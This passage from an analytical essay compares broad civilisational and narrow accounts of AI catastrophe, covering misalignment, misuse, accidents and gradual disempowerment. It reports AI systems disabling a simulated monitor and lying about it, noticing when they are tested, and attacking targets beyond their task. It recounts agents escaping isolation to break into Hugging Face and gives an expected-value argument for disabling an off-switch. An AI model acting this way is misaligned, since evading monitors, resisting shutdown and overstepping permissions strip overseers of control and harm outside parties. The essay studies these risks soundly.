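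Sceptics can use this history, but Orben mainly criticises the research for being slow and repetitive, and doesn't claim that every fear was baseless. Parents stopped worrying about radio because they had something newer to worry about, without anyone having to show that it was harmless. Some of the abandoned fears may have been partly right. In 2009 Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villages where mountains blocked television and radio signals with villages that had good reception. People with better reception took part in fewer social activities and trusted others less, though their village governments seemed to work just as well.

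### Do people imagine moral decline?

People may also be inclined to see decline where there is none. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions about changes in morality that pollsters had asked some 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so in the first years as in the last. Surveys of 354,000 people in 59 other countries gave nearly the same result. But when pollsters asked about the present, for example whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, the answers hardly changed over the years.

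Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together produce the illusion. People hear and notice more bad than good about strangers, which makes the present look worse than it is. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. In one of their experiments, Americans rated how kind and honest people had been at different times. They thought the decline had begun around the year they were born, and saw none in the twenty years before that. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a repeat of this experiment in which 533 people gave the same pattern of answers.

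Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that many of the old questions were vague, that all their own participants were American, and that they have not shown the two biases cause the illusion. Scott Alexander raises more serious problems in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*. Most of the questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few longer series, the share of Americans who trust other people fell from about 45 to 30 per cent in fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert treated this change as negligible because the year of the survey explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in answers.

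Alexander was not sure he had understood the statistics, but the arithmetic supports him. A small share of the variation can correspond to a large difference, as with social media and teenage distress. A steady fall in trust from 45 to 30 per cent of Americans would account for only about 0.8 per cent of the variation, although about one American in seven would have moved from trust to distrust.

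Alexander also points out that the questions leave out sex, religion, loyalty and hard work. Someone born in 1940 may be right that later generations fall short of the standards of 1940. In that case people would have lost an agreed standard without becoming less kind, which is close to what the culture premise claims. The two biases also don't explain Weber or Heidegger, who both described changes over centuries that nobody could remember. But the biases are a good reason to distrust a general feeling that life used to mean more.

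### What a bad record proves

Suppose that one new technology in a hundred is truly dangerous, and that critics warn about that one and about 79 of the 99 harmless ones. Only one warning in 80 is then right, so someone who hears a warning should put the chance of danger at 1.25 per cent, up from the 1 per cent she would have assumed without it. The sceptic is right that she learns almost nothing from the warning, but it gives her no reason to go below 1 per cent. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever anyone makes toast is not evidence that the house is fireproof. To show that a technology is safe, the sceptic needs evidence about the technology itself.

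Some warnings also look false only because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. After governments agreed to phase out the gases, chlorine levels began to fall, and scientists now expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. They measured the damage before the phase-out and the improvement after it, so they have good grounds for saying that it worked.

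The same defence is much weaker for the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy and Russia either, though they had prepared later and spent less. They may have benefited from repairs to software made elsewhere. The defence doesn't work at all for Ehrlich, because he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". By his own account, better wheat and more fertiliser could not have prevented them.

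Other warnings, such as those about leaded petrol, were right, but people ignored them for decades. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and judged that only four were. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. The cases mostly concerned chemicals, medicines and foods, for which researchers could count the people who became ill, so the result is better evidence about toxicologists' warnings than about predictions of civilisation's decline.

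### Records that only survivors can keep

When Ehrlich lost the bet, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that everything is going well so far. The comparison is a serious argument about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a warning that came true. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the anthropic shadow.

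The fact that no prophecy of extinction has come true is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If there were 1,000 inhabited planets, and technology was harmless on half of them but had an even chance of killing everyone within a century on the other half, about 750 planets would still have historians after a century. All of these historians would report that no prophecy of extinction had ever come true, including those on the 250 or so surviving dangerous planets. A historian who reasons from these numbers should lower her estimate of the chance that her own planet is dangerous from one in two to one in three. Some philosophers think she should stay at one in two, because she could never have observed anything except survival.

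This argument does not help most of the writers who predict the end of civilisation. A famine, a collapse of institutions or an empty way of life would leave plenty of people to describe it. The record of such predictions is therefore fairly complete, and sceptics may count the failures as evidence against similar warnings today.

### Novels or nuclear weapons?

The sceptic's argument also assumes that AI belongs with the technologies people once feared for no good reason. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance of it happening next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose a sceptic lists 20 entertainments that frightened parents, including novels and radio, none of which ended in catastrophe. Laplace's rule then gives AI a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5 per cent, of being the first. The chance rises to 1 in 4 if a pessimist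 lists only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which have not caused a global catastrophe either.

Neither figure is a serious estimate, and the second is high mainly because it rests on only two cases. But only the second list contains narrow escapes. In 1983 Soviet computers showed American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the computers were wrong. An influenza virus that killed perhaps 700,000 people starting in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

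Pessimists make a better argument when they name a feature of AI that earlier technologies lacked and that could cause the harm they fear. Saying that AI is new is not enough, since the director of the Child Study Association of America said the same of radio in 1935, because no lock could keep it out of the home. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's computers in July 2026, which earlier objects of alarm such as novels could not do. For an AI system that can act in this way, or help someone design a virus, nuclear weapons and pathogens are the more useful comparison. An AI companion is more like radio, since critics mostly fear its effect on the people who spend their evenings with it. Writers who use "AI" for both can borrow the alarm that suits weapons and pathogens while giving examples that are closer to radio.

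A writer in the Australian magazine Arena asks whether the fear of AI is "just another appearance of the apocalypse". The writer answers that people who dismiss the warnings assume humanity has some special protection from its own creations, and that the hydrogen bomb should have ended that assumption.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks catastrophe is impossible. But the writer also presents AI as the latest stage of a process that began with writing and continued with print. In this account, each new medium frees people from narrow lives and draws them away from meeting face to face. People survived writing and print, so this history supports a fear for the quality of life. The essay's only support for a fear of annihilation is its comparison with the bomb.

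### Mechanisms and dates

Warnings are easier to judge when they explain how the harm will come about and when.

| Warning | Mechanism | Date | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-health experts on leaded petrol, 1925 | Exhaust slowly poisons the public | None | Right |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Population outgrows food | The 1970s | Wrong |
| The World3 team, 1972 | Growth overshoots resources and pollution limits | Before 2100 | Undecided |
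| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Chlorine destroys ozone | Over several decades | Right, until governments acted |
| Turchin, 2010 | Rivalry within elites and popular discontent | By 2020 | Unrest grew, cause uncertain |
| Schmachtenberger | Rivalry multiplied by technology | None | Nothing to score |
| Kingsnorth | A culture without religion serves the Machine | None | Nothing to score |

Most civilisational accounts resemble the last two rows. Sceptics are therefore wrong to count them as failed forecasts, but nobody can count them as successes either. The case of lead shows that a warning can be useful without a date. The experts of 1925 named a poison that doctors could look for in people's blood, so others could check the mechanism long before anyone knew the full damage. Schmachtenberger could offer a similar check by saying, for example, how many AI companies he expects to abandon a safety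 commitment by 2030 because a rival would not make the same one.

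## How do narrower accounts explain the danger of AI?

Narrow accounts of AI risk, which attribute the danger to misaligned goals, misuse or accidents, come closer to offering such checks. They also developed with little influence from Weber or Heidegger.

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863. He argued that people were breeding machines by keeping the useful designs, and so creating their own successors. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people for repairs and, for a long time, to build new machines. Butler then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, they were already enslaved. He was at least half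 joking. Butler's machines gain power because people find them useful, not because they have wrong goals, so the letter is a precursor of arguments about gradual disempowerment more than of those about misalignment.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener described misalignment in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in, pointing to draughts programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory follows the owner's instructions too fast for him to notice his mistake. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine in time had better give it "the purpose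 which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The British statistician I. J. Good added a reason why machines might leave people far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his remark that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, but omits his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination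 of the human race.

Whether an explosion would happen depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. If the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits into 24 months. If each instead takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the tenth alone takes more than two years. Yudkowsky later wrote a long paper on this question, starting from Good's paragraph.

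### A system with the wrong goal

Bostrom gave the misalignment argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a more alarming version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers will build AI systems that plan and act better than people in almost every field.
2. Training cannot reliably give such a system the goals its developers intend.
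3. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it by gaining resources, staying switched on and preventing changes to the goal.
4. People could not stop or correct a system much more capable than they are.
5. Such a system would therefore probably take control from people, and might kill them all.

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, attributed the danger to indifference rather than hatred, since people need scarce resources that an AI system could use for something else. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* likewise warns of AI that is very good at achieving something other than what people want, and dismisses the idea of spontaneously evil machines as silly.

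Wiener's factory can illustrate the third premise. Suppose the system that runs it values only bottles. It will make 100 more truckloads if it stays on and none if the owner switches it off, but disabling the switch would reduce output by one truckload. If the owner has a probability *p* of using the switch, the system will make an average of 100(1 − *p*) truckloads if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. Disabling the switch therefore produces more bottles on average whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. *Why We Need Friendly AI* applies the same reasoning to humanity, which would be an obstacle to an AI system because people want to keep their resources.

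This result depends on the system treating bottles as all that matters. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a system unsure of what its owner wants can have a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the next batch is worth 10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Making the batch without asking is worth −2 on average, while letting a well-informed owner decide is worth 6. Nobody yet knows how to build this kind of uncertainty reliably into a modern language model. Still, the example supports the point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) that a capable system need not seek power or resist correction.

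Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the second premise. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. The comparison is imperfect because developers constantly test their systems and evolution had no equivalent process, although testing helps only if it reveals how a system will behave when it isn't being tested.

The best survey of the evidence up to late 2025 is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. In another experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements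 about doing so. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. The report nevertheless concludes that the systems of 2025 could not cause a lasting loss of control, because they failed at long tasks and often could not recover from simple setbacks.

Later systems are more worrying. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web. With its safety filters for hacking switched off, the model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3 per cent. The same day, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal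 tests, that model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set.

These results support the second premise, since the developers did not get the behaviour they intended. They are much weaker evidence for the third, because a model can exceed its instructions in order to finish a task without trying to gain lasting power.

### A person with the wrong goal

On the misuse account, the AI system does exactly what its user asks, so better alignment with the user's wishes increases the danger. The premise is that some people want to do great harm but lack the skill. If AI supplies the skill, safeguards do not prevent this, and other obstacles are too weak to stop these people, attacks will become more frequent or more destructive.

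The danger of AI giving an attacker knowledge depends heavily on the other obstacles he faces. Suppose someone who wants to make a biological weapon has a 10 per cent chance of learning enough, a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 10 per cent chance of doing the laboratory work correctly. He succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time. If AI raises his chance of learning enough to 90 per cent, he succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time, which is nine times as often but still rare. If it also triples his chance in the laboratory, he succeeds 5.4 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why researchers want to know whether AI helps with practical work as well as knowledge.

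AI systems already do very well at tasks that require specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which one OpenAI model beat 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. But another study in the report found that only 3 per cent of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards.

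The evidence on practical work is less clear. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks chosen to resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. AI made no detectable difference to the main measure, the share of people who completed the core tasks. This was 5.2 per cent in the AI group and 6.6 per cent in the other group.

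That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but no comparable trial of the much stronger 2026 models had appeared by October.

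AI may help experts more than novices. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check such judgements, because publishing the details could help an attacker.

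The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory. In one competition, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could not establish whether AI had increased the total harm from cyberattacks, since better detection may explain part of the rise in reported cases. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The report also stated that no AI system had carried out a complete attack alone, but this was already out of date by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale for hacking ability, and limited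 access to the model's full capabilities.

### An ordinary technology in careless hands

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They call it "normal" because even an important technology changes society only as fast as organisations learn to use it, which usually takes decades. They cite estimates that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

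Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems will fail in ways that tests do not reveal, and that organisations in a hurry will rely on them anyway. Where regulators and courts are weak, the failures will continue to cause harm. The likely result is a long series of accidents and injustices like those of earlier technologies, with similarly familiar remedies, such as audits, liability and limits on what a system may do without permission. They think a sudden takeover is unlikely, because few organisations would give great power to a system that had not first proved reliable with less power.

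The failures are well documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes examples such as legal briefs citing non-existent cases and a chatbot that invented a reduced fare for bereaved airline passengers. Leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. Agents, which carry out many steps without supervision, make such errors more serious. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

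Accidents can also be large. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work. For instance, if many banks relied on the same model, they might all make the same bad trade at once.

Chin also sorts risks by whether anyone intends the harm and whether the AI system is competent, and the narrow accounts differ on these two questions. A terrorist intends harm and needs a competent system. A misaligned system is competent at the wrong thing, and nobody intends the harm it does. In an accident, nobody intends harm either, and the system fails at what people asked of it.

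The 2026 incidents challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Slow adoption gave no protection at Hugging Face, because the agents were still inside a developer's own evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that poor isolation and excessive permissions are ordinary security failures, and that normal product testing worked when OpenAI found a defect in GPT-6.1 Astra and held it back. Both replies are reasonable, but they would become much less so if each new generation of models escaped the controls that had worked on the last.

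In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared views with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI might take over within a few years. Both sides accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree about whether one will arrive soon.

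### Tests and probabilities

None of these arguments depends on a premise about culture or meaning. Even in a devout country where everyone agreed on how to live, the bottle factory would make more bottles with its switch disabled, and a hospital could buy a diagnostic program that did not work. Misuse requires only a few people with terrible aims, and such people can have a strong shared purpose, as the members of Aum Shinrikyo did. A loss of meaning might increase the number of people with such aims, but the misuse account holds even if the number stays the same.

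Researchers can therefore leave aside the question of whether life has lost its meaning, and test each account directly.

| Account | What researchers can measure | What would weaken the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment | How often models exceed their instructions when they seem to be unobserved | The rate falls towards zero as models become more capable |
| Misuse | How much more people achieve with AI than without it | Large trials of the best models find no gain |
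| Accidents in a normal technology | How failures change after audits, liability and tighter permissions | Serious failures keep increasing despite these measures |

These tests concern early steps in each argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step does not establish all the steps that would lead to extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct also has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt. They give no probability of their own.

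In a report completed in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step by which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. He gave a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks. If so, he saw an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build them, and a 40 per cent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. He then estimated a 65 per cent chance that such systems would seek power in very harmful ways, a 40 per cent chance that they would disempower nearly all of humanity, and a 95 per cent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith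 later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Other estimates vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-term events, debated such risks for several months. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The debate hardly brought the groups' estimates closer. Ord's figure for AI is not directly comparable, because he also counted catastrophes that people might survive.

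In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which is too vague to check against events. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

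Estimates are more useful when forecasters tie them to something measurable. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over a decade. It rose to 1.5 per cent a year, or about 14 per cent over a decade, if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to about 0.4 per cent a year if governments and companies then adopted strong safeguards. Most of the specialists had not expected AI to reach that level before 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done so. Hong's trial suggests that a model with a high score on such a test may not help novices much, so the 1.5 per cent estimate could be too high.

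The tournament's forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. When the institute compared individual forecasters, those who had been more accurate about the first few years were not clearly more or less worried about extinction by the end of the century, so the experts' better forecast of AI progress is little reason to trust their higher estimate of extinction.

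## Where do the broad and the narrow accounts really disagree?

Some of the best-known writing on AI risk falls between the civilisational accounts and the three narrow ones. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave an early example in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected people to lose control slowly, rather than be suddenly overpowered by a malicious machine, because AI would be best at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones. If it leaves its strategy to systems that learn by trial and error, reports may fall because the systems have found ways to discourage victims from reporting crimes. People would notice such failures and choose better measures, but in time that job would also become too complicated for them to do without AI.

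Christiano thought a sudden breakdown might follow. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. Once people depended too heavily on automation to recover from many systems failing together, the influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to cooperate. His story concerns a whole society, but its root cause is narrow, since he presents both dangers as what happens if researchers fail to solve alignment.

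Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as a stock trader and in AI safety, saw the market as the cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagined software that does managers' jobs so well that companies without it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and robotics begin to trade mostly with one another, until they need no human workers or customers. Consumers enjoy very cheap goods, so regulators can't prove any harm. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

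Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind. Humanity died out each time. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. On this view, shutting down one company's AI system would not help much. But Critch chose the ending of every version, so the variations illustrate what he means by a robust process but don't show that real markets contain one.

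The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two routes to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of jobs and deepfakes have ruined public debate. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to help one another.

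A misuse account already covers the cyberattack. Kasirzadeh adds an explanation of why an attack that a healthy society would survive might destroy a weakened one. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent.

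### When nobody needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer the most fully developed of these accounts. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states shape people's lives, and at present they serve people fairly well.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
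3. As AI takes over these roles, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI will supply these more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or change what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

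Wages have made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues think this is much of the reason the economy produces what people want. If AI did nearly all the work, less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

The argument about states is similar. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from people's work. Censoring the press would gain its rulers 10 units, but it would also make people a quarter less productive, which would cost 20. Even selfish rulers therefore have a reason to leave newspapers alone. If AI later brings in 80 units and people only 20, censorship costs 5 units and becomes worthwhile for the rulers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue, which are often less attentive to their citizens.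 They add that soldiers and police can refuse orders, a last protection that automated forces might remove.

Culture is the least obvious case. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed in it used to disappear along with its believers. AI systems could keep such an ideology going and test thousands of versions to find the most persuasive one.

This happens if managers, officials and customers keep choosing the cheaper or more convenient option, even if no AI system disobeys anybody.

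### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that states, markets and culture can correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each can also corrupt the others, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Using one to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then depend on the government more than it depends on them.

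Alaska is a small test of that worry. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half. Two years later he abandoned his campaign for re-election, and the winner had promised to restore the full amount. People who received money from the state could evidently still punish its leaders. But most adult Alaskans also have jobs, and American courts and elections protect them, so their position is much stronger than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

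Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. They do little paid work and no military service, but many rich countries spend more on pensions than on schools, largely because old people vote. Voting can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender of the theory could reply that votes count only while human officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result. If that is true, automating government and the army is much more dangerous than automating offices.

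The most recent challenge comes from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group treat technology as the driving force and people as passive, much as Ellul did. He says that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out opposition that could slow or reverse the process. This is a little unfair, because both accounts include opposition, though it never succeeds for long. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in her account citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI and limits on what it may own, but expect countries that hold back to fall behind.

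Jedlička also argues that people will react to what they expect AI to do, and not only to what it does. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take most jobs could cause strikes, nationalisation or violence before it takes them. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity. It makes people less likely to lose power gradually, but a society that fights over AI could end up worse off.

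Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching the share of income that goes to wages, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that people still create. Wages alone would be a poor guide, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with their theory for years.

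### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

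| Reading | What it explains | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment | Why agents pursued information about the scoring by means that their developers had not approved | Why the controls around them failed, and why some 500 agents did not join |
| Accident | How a test could harm an outside company, since the isolation did not work | Why the agents used the gap to attack someone |
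| Civilisational | Why a company would build and test powerful hacking agents before it could reliably contain them | Why this test failed when others did not |

The readings are compatible. Critch makes a similar point about an imaginary war that starts when a faulty warning system reports an attack. Better sensors would make such a war less likely, and so would less hostility between the two countries. In the Hugging Face case, the civilisational reading has the least direct support. Rivalry could explain why OpenAI ran the test when it did, but showing this would take evidence from inside the company, such as a request for more time that managers refused because of a competitor.

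### What counts as the catastrophe?

Everyone in this debate would call human extinction a catastrophe. They disagree more about what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, a future in which people are comfortable but powerless. People might live well on investments or public payments while AI systems made nearly all the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. Those peoples lost their power largely through war and the seizure of their land, so the comparison is more useful for understanding what such a position is like than how people might drift into it.

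If the loss of influence were permanent, it would meet the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. Someone with a narrow account can accept that and still think preventing billions of deaths is more urgent. The two sides can also agree on the facts of the Hugging Face break-in but describe it differently. On a narrow account, it is mainly a warning of something worse. A civilisational critic may add that it was already a wrong, because a company's experiment harmed people who had no say in it.

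Evidence could show whether people without influence stay comfortable, though not how much freedom is worth compared with comfort. If living standards usually fell in countries where governments had stopped depending on their citizens, holders of narrow accounts would have a reason to treat lost influence as an early stage of material disaster. If citizens in such countries often regained their influence peacefully, holders of broad accounts should be less sure that the loss would be permanent. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late twentieth century, but Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to their rulers' need for educated workers. A peaceful recovery where rulers had no such need would be better evidence that lost influence can be regained.

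### Are the system's goals or society's incentives to blame?

Critch thinks the disagreement is partly a choice of description, like explaining a body through chemistry or biology. The same catastrophe could be described as many companies and AI systems together destroying humanity, or as competition gradually pushing people out. The first description suggests giving each system better goals, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to compete. He thinks both remedies are probably necessary.

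The question is still partly empirical, because changing a cause should change the outcome. Suppose OpenAI trained its next agents differently but kept the same deadlines and rivals. If the agents stopped breaking out of tests, the problem was mostly in the training. If several companies kept having break-ins despite quite different training methods, and those with more time to prepare had far fewer, the incentives would be more to blame.

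There has been more than one such case. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. This counts against blaming a single careless company, but it does not help choose between the other explanations, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the same market and train their models in broadly similar ways. A publicly funded laboratory with no product to sell would be a more useful comparison, if it built agents of similar ability.

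### Can people deal with the risks one at a time?

Chin, who classifies catastrophic AI risks, treats gradual loss of control as one pathway among several. Nobody intends it, many AI systems contribute to it, and small changes can have disproportionate effects. Developers can do little about it before they release a model, so most of the work falls to those who manage AI's place in society and ensure people's needs are met. On this approach, a government could make its labour ministry responsible for gradual loss of control and its security agency responsible for cyberattacks.

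Kasirzadeh would object that the two agencies' problems make each other worse. In her scenario the blackout is so destructive because markets are already unstable and citizens no longer believe what they are told. The earlier example of five hazards with a shared driver showed how much people could gain by removing that driver, if one exists. But risks can interact without sharing a driver, and interaction alone is a reason for the agencies to talk to each other, not a reason to redesign society.

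Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* combines both approaches. He discusses the dangers one at a time in most of the essay, but his worry about democracy in an economy that no longer needs most people is very close to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. The two views are compatible because a company can improve its tests while a legislature works on taxes and elections. They would conflict only if one of these efforts undermined the other.

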